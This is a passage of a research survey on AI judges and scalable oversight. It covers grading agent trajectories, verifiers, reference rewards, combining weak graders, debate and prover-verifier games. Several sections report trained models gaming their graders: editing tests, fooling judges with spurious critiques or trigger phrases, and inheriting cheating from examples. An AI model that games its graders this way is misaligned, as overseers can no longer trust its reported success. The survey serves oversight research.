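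Without the instruction, the judge Qwen 3.6 27B called nearly all recordings of every kind successful. When it had the instruction but only the last screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. A judge therefore has to compare the instruction with what happened during the task.

Some judges received the whole recording at once, as reduced screenshots and a list of actions. Others worked as agents and used tools to open the parts they selected. The table shows results for the hardest 528 attempts. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give Youden's index *J* and the share of accepted attempts that would be real successes if 10% of all attempts succeeded.

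| Judge | Access to the recording | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts rejected | *J* | Real successes among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 0.62 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 0.55 | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 0.55 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 0.52 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 0.37 | 25% |
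| Gemma 4 31B | All at once | 63.0% | 57.1% | 0.20 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | With tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | −0.06 | 9% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. Its *J* is 0.718 − 0.100, or about 0.62, which by the theory of imperfect grades is more than enough for training to move in the right direction. But if an agent succeeds on one attempt in ten, most of the attempts this judge accepts are still failures:

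$$\frac{0.10\times0.718}{0.10\times0.718+0.90\times0.100}\approx 44\%$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B without them have the same *J*, but Gemini rejects a third of the correct attempts, while Qwen accepts over a third of the wrong ones. At a 10% success rate, the ratio *J*/*σ*, which sets the initial speed of learning, is about 1.5 for Gemini and 1.1 for Qwen. Their balanced accuracy, 77.7% and 77.6%, doesn't reflect this difference.

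Gemma 4 31B did worse when it had tools, apparently because it hardly used them. The instructions required judges to look at one or more screenshots, and Gemma opened an average of 1.0 per trajectory. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 and made nearly 19 tool calls. Grading a long trajectory involves searching for evidence, which is itself an agent task. A model that is bad at such tasks may search badly even if it could interpret the right screenshot. This makes it less likely that a judge can be much less capable than the agent it grades.

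Judges had the most trouble with harmful side effects. Over the full collection, GPT-5.5 with tools both rejected and correctly classified 24% of the trajectories that had one, and none of the other nine judges with tools did so for more than about 12%. The judges may have rejected more of these trajectories for other stated reasons.

The figures in the table are weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers chose these 528 attempts for their difficulty. Three open models each judged every attempt eight times, and an attempt counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. On the easier attempts, GPT-5.5 with tools had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, and even Gemma with tools reached 87.5%, a *J* of 0.75. Gemma's slightly negative *J* on the hard attempts is also close enough to zero that it could be due to chance.

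The wrong attempts are also unusual, because the annotators designed the instructions so that mix-ups would be easy to miss. Real agents also crash, get stuck in loops or give up, which a judge should recognise more easily. On the other hand, unlike the web agents, the people in the recordings didn't write misleading accounts of their own work. Training also tends to remove the obvious failures first, so a trainee's remaining failures may resemble the ones in this collection more over time.

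### Giving the judge better evidence

If judges fail mainly because they miss or misread evidence, a better procedure could restore much of their advantage over the agent. The most detailed attempt for web tasks is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed mainly at Microsoft. It uses a language model repeatedly, for one small question at a time:

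1. Write a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the trajectory, so that the criteria don't adapt to what the agent happened to do.
2. Rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. Keep the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Extract the evidence in each of those screenshots.
5. Settle which conditional criteria apply. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria should count.
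6. Compare the rubric's assumptions with what the screenshots show, for example that a product no longer exists.
7. Score every criterion again, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own claims.
8. Look separately for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as buying a warranty along with a product.
9. Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
10. Locate each failure in the trajectory and classify it.

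The system reports a process score and a yes-or-no outcome. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned on the criteria that apply. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page and has no password can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. Separating the two in training could keep an agent from losing reward for obstacles it could not get past.

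Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, using human labels on trajectories by Fara-7B, a small web agent. They developed the system on 140 of the trajectories, and an outside company's annotators labelled 106 others. The table gives the share of failures that each judge accepted (false positives) and the share of successes it rejected (false negatives):

| Judge | Model | False positives, 140 | False negatives, 140 | False positives, 106 | False negatives, 106 |
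|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The 8% false positive rate is more trustworthy than the 1%, because Rosset and colleagues were adjusting the system while they measured the 1% on the 140 trajectories. The difference matters a lot for an agent that rarely succeeds. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, about 88% of accepted trajectories would be real successes with a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 49% with a rate of 8%.

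Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design, and the table's results on the outside labels support them. Older judges using the same model accepted more than three times as many failures. But on the 140 development trajectories, changing the model in WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10%. Good design and a strong model both seem to help.

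The Universal Verifier agreed with outside annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Its Cohen's kappa with them was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators then read the system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have overlooked real failures, as Rosset and colleagues believe, or the reasoning may have swayed them.

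This raises doubts about the human labels in other studies. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures. If they are right, the judges in AgentRewardBench were even less precise than the published figures suggest.

The Universal Verifier doesn't show that a weak model can grade a strong agent, because its grader, GPT-5.2, is far more capable than the agent, Fara-7B. Much of the verifier's grading ability also came from a human expert, who spent three weeks designing it and produced about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the design principles but no prompts, it took about a day to build a verifier that reached about 70% of the expert version's agreement with human labels. It tended to make small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that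 had helped the expert's version most.

#### Inspecting the result directly

A recording contains only what appeared on the screen, but a grader may also be able to examine the files, databases and programs the agent left behind. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored these for many of their 516 trajectories and let judges inspect them. On search tasks, the judges could search the web. With this access, GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes accepted, rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5% to 77.3%.

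With this access, GPT-5-mini did better than the larger GPT-5 did without it (61.0%), though not better than Gemini 3 Pro (75.1%). This is encouraging for weaker graders because the extra evidence made up for a difference in ability. The absolute scores are less impressive, since a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 67% if half the trajectories are successes.

Tools helped both of these judges but made Gemma and Qwen worse in AgentHorizon. This may be because the AgentHorizon tools only let a judge reread the recording, while a judge in AJ-Bench could learn things that the recording didn't contain. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

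A program can often check a task's result more reliably than a judge can. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, used AI agents to build checkers for 33 desktop applications. These checkers read the application's internal data instead of its screen. They agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 completed tasks, while a judge that studied the screenshots agreed on 95.

The tasks averaged about seven requirements each. On single requirements the difference was smaller, with 97.3% agreement for the checkers and 92.2% for the judge. Many of the important mistakes were tiny on screen. For example, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen looks almost the same, but a program that reads the cells gets different values.

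The comparison favours programs, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program could check. They excluded 17 tasks that had a requirement someone would have to check by eye, such as that an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

Although the judge was less accurate, it helped to improve the checkers. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of the judge, a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of these errors, which raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge only had to flag possible errors for a closer look, so false alarms did no lasting harm.

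#### Splitting the task into subgoals

Judges may also do better if they can follow a long task as a series of smaller ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, labelling every step of a trajectory.

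The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers. GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about a sixteenth as much, agreed 91.2% of the time. But Luna is almost as strong an agent as Sol on these tasks, completing 74.4% of them compared with Sol's 74.8%.

Each task has nine subgoals, so if Sol's errors were independent, about 43% of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict, compared with 34% for the human reviewers.

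Judges were much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was possible. Sol scored 61.9 out of 100 on a version of F1, while the reviewers scored 91.6. The annotators marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases, and Sol did so in 5.1%. A judge with this bias would tend to penalise an agent that correctly reports that it can't do what the user wants, and might reward one that pretends to have done it.

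Judges were also much worse than people at recognising whether a single step made progress (74.7 against 94.1). Rewarding each step of a trajectory, and not only the result, would require getting these judgments right.

### Work that takes as long as a research project

Research is harder to divide into subgoals with clear answers, and readers can struggle to tell a good paper from one that only looks good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave two research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

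These graders were unusually well prepared because they had worked on the same questions. A judge that sees only the finished paper would have to notice its weaknesses without that experience. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But the agents succeeded at the engineering and still fell short overall, so a grader that checked only whether the code ran would have badly overrated their work.

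Even when a task is scored automatically, how the grader treats cheating can change the conclusion. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly four times, passes the check by cheating three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. If the model must succeed at least half the time to be considered capable of the task, it qualifies under the first and third rules but not the second. The choice of rule matters more in training than in a published score,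 because a grader that counts cheating as success makes cheating more common.

### Training on judges' verdicts

All of these studies measure how accurately judges grade existing trajectories. An agent's improvement also depends on how training uses the grades. Ordinary GRPO, for example, penalizes every step of a failed 120-step trajectory equally, even if only one step caused the failure.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, changed this without changing the verdicts. Their checkers were programs made up of smaller checks, for example that the agent booked a flight, chose the right route and stayed within the budget. Their method looks in the log for the action that caused each check to pass or fail, and adjusts the advantage of that action:

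$$A_{i,t}^{\text{final}}=A_i+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(C_{i,t},-c,c)$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the ordinary advantage of trajectory *i*, *C<sub>i,t</sub>* is the extra credit or blame for action *t*, *λ* sets how much the adjustment counts, and *c* limits its size. If the log doesn't clearly link an action to a check, the action keeps its ordinary advantage.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with plain GRPO completed 72.8% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text. With the adjustment, it completed 91.0%. Its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 56.8% to 81.7%. The program judged success the same way in both versions, so the accuracy of the final verdicts can't explain the difference. A judge might also be able to assign credit to single actions, but it would have to recognise progress much better than the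 judges Wang and colleagues tested.

AgentRewardBench lists several earlier projects, including NNetNav, that trained an agent on trajectories selected by a judge. These projects generally took the agent's improvement as evidence that the judge was good, without checking its verdicts directly. AgentRewardBench tested NNetNav's judge with a newer model behind it and found that only 52.5% of the trajectories it accepted were successes.

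An agent may therefore improve even if nearly half of its examples are failures, because the selected trajectories still contained more successes than the unselected ones. Imitating any reasonable trajectory can also teach an agent how to operate a browser. An agent that copies a fixed selection has less opportunity to search for its judge's weaknesses than one that earns reward for new attempts. DeepSeek-V4's training used a judge's scores for whole trajectories in reinforcement learning, but that judge was as strong as the model being trained.

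Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found no study that trained agents on long tasks to measure the effect of grading errors. So nobody has published a clear answer on how training for thousands of steps on the verdicts of a judge with a *J* of 0.6 affects an agent, or whether it matters that the judge is weaker than the agent. Results from shorter tasks don't settle these questions, since some of Plesner's cheap judges trained good models while Liu's trainees learned to fool their judges.

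OpenComputer's tasks would suit an experiment on whether a weaker judge can train a stronger agent, because its checkers could measure success independently of the judge. Researchers could train separate copies of one agent on the weaker judge's verdicts, the checkers' verdicts, and rewards unrelated to success, then compare the copies on new tasks.

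## Ways to strengthen a weaker grader

Tools for inspecting an agent's work can partly make up for a grader's lack of ability. Developers can also show the grader good answers, let it compute for longer, give it other models' criticism of the work, train the agent to write work that is easier to check, or replace the grader as the agent improves.

### Reference answers

A grader that has a reference answer the trainee can't see may only need to compare the trainee's answer with it. Some methods don't need a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe one called RLPR, which lets the trainee reason about a question and then measures the probability the trainee assigns to the reference answer. On general questions, this score ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge and 61% for a rule checker. It still scores correct answers too low when their wording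 differs from the reference.

A grant-writing task has no single right answer to compare with, but a developer may have thousands of good examples. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) turns such examples into a reward. A judge model receives a task and one final answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is one of the examples rather than the trainee's. This probability is the trainee's entire reward. The judge trains alongside the trainee, so if the trainee produces a feature that wrongly raises the judge's estimate, that feature soon appears in answers labelled as the trainee's, and the judge learns to reject it.

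Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks with exact answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, combining given numbers to reach a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives scores on new problems, out of 100:

| Task | Trainee | Judge of the same size | Larger judge | Exact checker | Imitating the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
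| Multiplication | 0.6B | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Reaching a target | 1.7B | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 | 94.5 |

With a large enough judge, the method matched or beat training with an exact checker, although Bou and colleagues trained for longer with the judges. On the hardest problems, a judge can have an advantage because it gives different scores to different wrong answers, while a checker gives them all zero.

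These results do little to support the case for weaker graders. None of the trained judges was smaller than its trainee, and larger judges consistently produced better trainees. The judges' instructions for the first two tasks also defined a valid answer, so the judges didn't have to infer the goal from examples alone. In the multiplication runs, each problem came up about 19 times, so the judge may have memorised part of the answer key.

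Continuing to train the judge mattered a lot on open-ended work. Bou and colleagues asked a model to write abstracts of scientific papers and rewarded it when Claude Haiku 4.5, which they did not train further, mistook its abstract for a real one. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The abstracts stayed varied when they used a judge that kept training.

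In the most realistic experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles, with a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge. Biomedical researchers then tried to tell its abstracts from real ones, and picked the wrong one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. This test measured whether the abstracts looked real, not whether they were good. The trained model learned to motivate its hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it must have invented because it had only a title to work from.

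Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply this kind of reward by a checker's verdict, so an answer has to pass the check and resemble human work. On a number puzzle where the trainee could cheat by editing the tests, this raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training with the checker alone ended in cheating. When they used only the judge's reward to train a model to fix bugs, it learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy didn't improve. It is easy to see from the examples how large an edit is, but hard to see whether it is correct.

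#### When the trainee surpasses the references

References also set a ceiling. Suppose answers of some kind *z* make up a share *ρ*(*z*) of the references and a share *π*(*z*) of the trainee's answers. A perfect judge would then give them the reward

$$D(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

If the trainee's answers have the same mix as the references, every answer earns ½ and the trainee has nothing left to learn. An answer better than every reference has a *ρ* of zero, so it earns nothing. A perfect judge of resemblance would therefore train the trainee to match the references even if it could write better answers.

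This is not a problem for multiplication, because no answer can be better than the correct one and a program can supply the references. In the experiment with number puzzles, the references came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the trainee, and a program removed the wrong ones. Scientists wrote the abstracts. A developer training the strongest model has no stronger model to ask, and eventually will have no better human author either. The developer can still build problems backwards from their answers, wait for results such as the outcome of an experiment, or collect answers from people or models given much more time than the trainee. The trainee's own best answers could also serve as references, but choosing them again requires a grader.

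### More computation

A grader can reason for longer or grade the same attempt several times, as DeepSeek's grader did with proofs, but repeated grading can't catch a flaw that the grader always misses.

The trainee can also supply the repetition itself. In TTRL, it answers each question many times and earns reward for answers that match its most common one. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of one run, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly earned no reward. The method raised one model's score on a mathematics contest from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another study, however, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse on large training sets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept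 rising.

#### Weighting weak graders

Different graders may make different mistakes, so combining several could help more than running one repeatedly. A simple vote counts good and bad graders equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that gives better graders more weight. It estimates how good the graders are almost entirely from how often they agree with each other.

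This works if the graders' errors are independent: once we know whether an answer is correct, one grader's vote says nothing more about another's. Let *p* be the share of correct answers, *S<sub>i</sub>* grader *i*'s vote (1 to accept, 0 to reject) and *J<sub>i</sub>* its Youden's index. The covariance of two graders' votes, which measures how far they agree beyond chance, is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=p(1-p)\,J_iJ_j$$

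Two independent graders can agree beyond chance only if both graders' votes depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the covariance between votes is 0.12 for graders 1 and 2, 0.04 for graders 1 and 3, and 0.03 for graders 2 and 3. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 gives *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub> = 0.48, *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>3</sub> = 0.16 and *J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>3</sub> = 0.12. If the graders are better than chance, the only solution is *J*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8, *J*<sub>2</sub> = 0.6 and *J*<sub>3</sub> = 0.2. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem numerically. To estimate *p*, it needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

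Weaver then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. If another accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so one vote from the first grader outweighs five from graders like the second.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times. Their method, Weaver, then picked one answer by combining weighted scores from 33 open judges and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. A perfect grader would have reached 91.9%. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%, so the weighting seems to matter a lot.

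Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on new questions from the same benchmarks, although it was 175 times smaller than the model it graded. A small model can therefore do the grading after being trained on the scores of larger ones, at least on familiar kinds of question. But Weaver struggled on a very hard set of contest problems, where few of the 100 answers were correct. The researchers also used Weaver only to select answers, not to train the model that produced them, so that model could not learn to exploit Weaver's weaknesses.

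#### Shared errors

Weaver's calculation treats agreement between graders as a sign of accuracy, so its estimates can be badly wrong if graders share errors. Suppose one good grader has a *J* of 0.8, and two poor graders each have a *J* of 0.2 and always vote the same way as each other. If half of the answers are correct and every grader accepts half, the same equations give the poor graders a *J* of 1 and the good one a *J* of 0.16.

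Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation *φ* between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

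$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/*φ*, about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, hardly more than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli estimates for independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

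Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a set of preference questions with fixed answers, the nine judges again provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges. Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem, because the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges in that study that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

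Kohli tried two established ways of weighting the votes, and they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Weaver gained much more from weighting, probably because its graders' accuracies differed by up to 37.5 points, while the error rates of Kohli's judges all lay between 28% and 36%. Weighting can give more influence to the better graders, but it can't correct an error that all the graders make. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn to trigger these shared errors. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested combined judges in training.

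### Critique and debate

A judge that can't find a flaw alone may still be able to confirm one that another model points out. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and by 2024 similar model critics were finding bugs in code, although they also reported bugs that didn't exist. In a debate, two models argue for opposing positions in front of the judge. In early experiments, human or model judges answered questions about stories. Debate mostly helped when the judge couldn't read the story, so part of the benefit came from the quotations the debaters supplied.

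#### Why debate could help a limited judge

Suppose a judge must check a debater's total for about a million numbers but has time to look up only one of them. The debater must split the list in half and state a total for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original total. If the original total is false, at least one of the half totals is too, and the opponent points to a false one. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up.

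Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Their main theoretical result, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, is that a judge with polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much harder problems, such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A judge who can't analyse such a game can still find the answer by watching two perfect players play it once.

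#### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the example with the million numbers, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses cases where neither debater knows, using an example from Beth Barnes. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can use a fast test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent can't say which claim is wrong.

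If the judge rules for the first debater whenever the opponent doesn't find an error, a dishonest debater can win by hiding one false step among many. But if the judge instead rules against arguments with too many steps, honest debaters with long, valid arguments will lose.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to locate the error. In the example, the opponent could give each claim a probability of 99.9%, which means expecting one false claim among the thousand, so the argument doesn't establish that the number is prime. The first debater can challenge an estimate that is clearly off, but that doesn't help here because they don't know where the false claim is either.

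The drawback is that small doubts about many true claims can also defeat an honest argument. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that holds even if all the estimates are slightly off, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

#### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its solution without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The percentages are the share of problems each model solved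 alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B (67.7%) | GPT-OSS-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

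In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Most of the benefit came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the false positive rate, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions. False negatives hardly changed. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

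The logic results are encouraging for weak graders because Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the judges' verdicts.

#### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. The model was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. They used the answer key only for evaluation.

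The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, and the trainee started slightly below that. The trainee peaked at 72.6% when trained on the judge's verdicts alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% with an exact checker. Debate with the critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the peaks reached with the judge alone and with the checker.

This is unusually direct evidence for the argument, because the trainee overtook a fixed grader while learning from its verdicts. Some of the improvement may come from abilities that almost any reward would have brought out, but training with and without the critic used the same judge. The bigger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without the critic, the trainee learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. A developer without an answer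 key can't see when accuracy peaks, so this stability probably matters more than the extra two points.

The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured long texts, so critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also prevents the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. The trainee learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critique compensated for this.

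Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the models were already too good at the task to learn much from debating. An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found what its title states. It also cites theoretical work which found that dishonest debaters can win if the judge makes systematic errors. A varied panel of judges might reduce that risk, to the extent that the judges' errors differ.

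### Work that is easier to check

Developers can also leave the grader unchanged and train the stronger model to write solutions that the grader can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model called the prover writes solutions, and a weaker model called the verifier checks them. The paper calls a prover checkable if its solutions are correct and convince the verifier, and no dishonest prover of the same kind can convince the verifier of a wrong solution.

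In one study, researchers trained a single prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so it learned to recognize the tricks that had fooled it. On school mathematics, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time to check the helpful solutions also became better at judging them.

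Training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct, so the method only works on tasks with an answer key. A developer has to hope that the prover will still write clearly on other tasks. The prover also becomes less accurate than one trained only to be correct, because it has to avoid approaches that the verifier can't follow. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss by training a solver only to be correct and having a separate translator rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. The translation has to be faithful so that the solver's mistakes remain visible. The paper proves that the game's stable outcomes are exactly the translators whose output is faithful and checkable, and it reports no legibility tax in its experiments. Some solutions may still have no version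 that a much weaker model can follow.

### Each generation grades the next

If a grader can train a somewhat stronger model, that model can grade the next one, so the grader never has to be much weaker than its trainee. Leike's recursive reward modelling, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces to a 2018 proposal, is a chain of this kind.

At every step, the current grader must keep a positive *J* on the new trainee's attempts, including those that appear only late in training. The trainee must also become a better judge, and experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that getting better at the task doesn't automatically bring this about. The new grader must also not have learned to accept the old grader's mistakes.

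Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimates how often such a chain would succeed. The study had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means scoring about ten points out of eleven. From these ratings, it calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

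| Game | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the systems get stronger. Debate did far better than the other games, but it still failed almost half the time. These figures are for single contests and don't measure whether a trainee improves, so they aren't the odds that a chain of training runs would work.

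A long chain can fail often even when each step is reliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed only 60% of the time. Smaller steps are each less likely to fail, but the chain needs more of them. Halving the step size therefore helps only if it cuts the failure rate per step by about half or more.

An error can also pass down the chain without any step appearing to fail. If the first judge always misses one kind of security flaw, the model it trains may keep writing code with that flaw and accept it when it becomes the next judge. Every later generation then earns full reward for flawed code. Random errors don't persist this way because the next model averages them out.

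Models have inherited errors from other models in experiments over a single generation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from another model's worked examples, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the examples that failed an accurate check solved the problem. Developers can do this only for errors they can check for.

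Retraining the judge on the tricks that trainees discover can partly prevent trainees from inheriting the judge's flaws. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers found phrases that made a judge accept wrong answers and trained it to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

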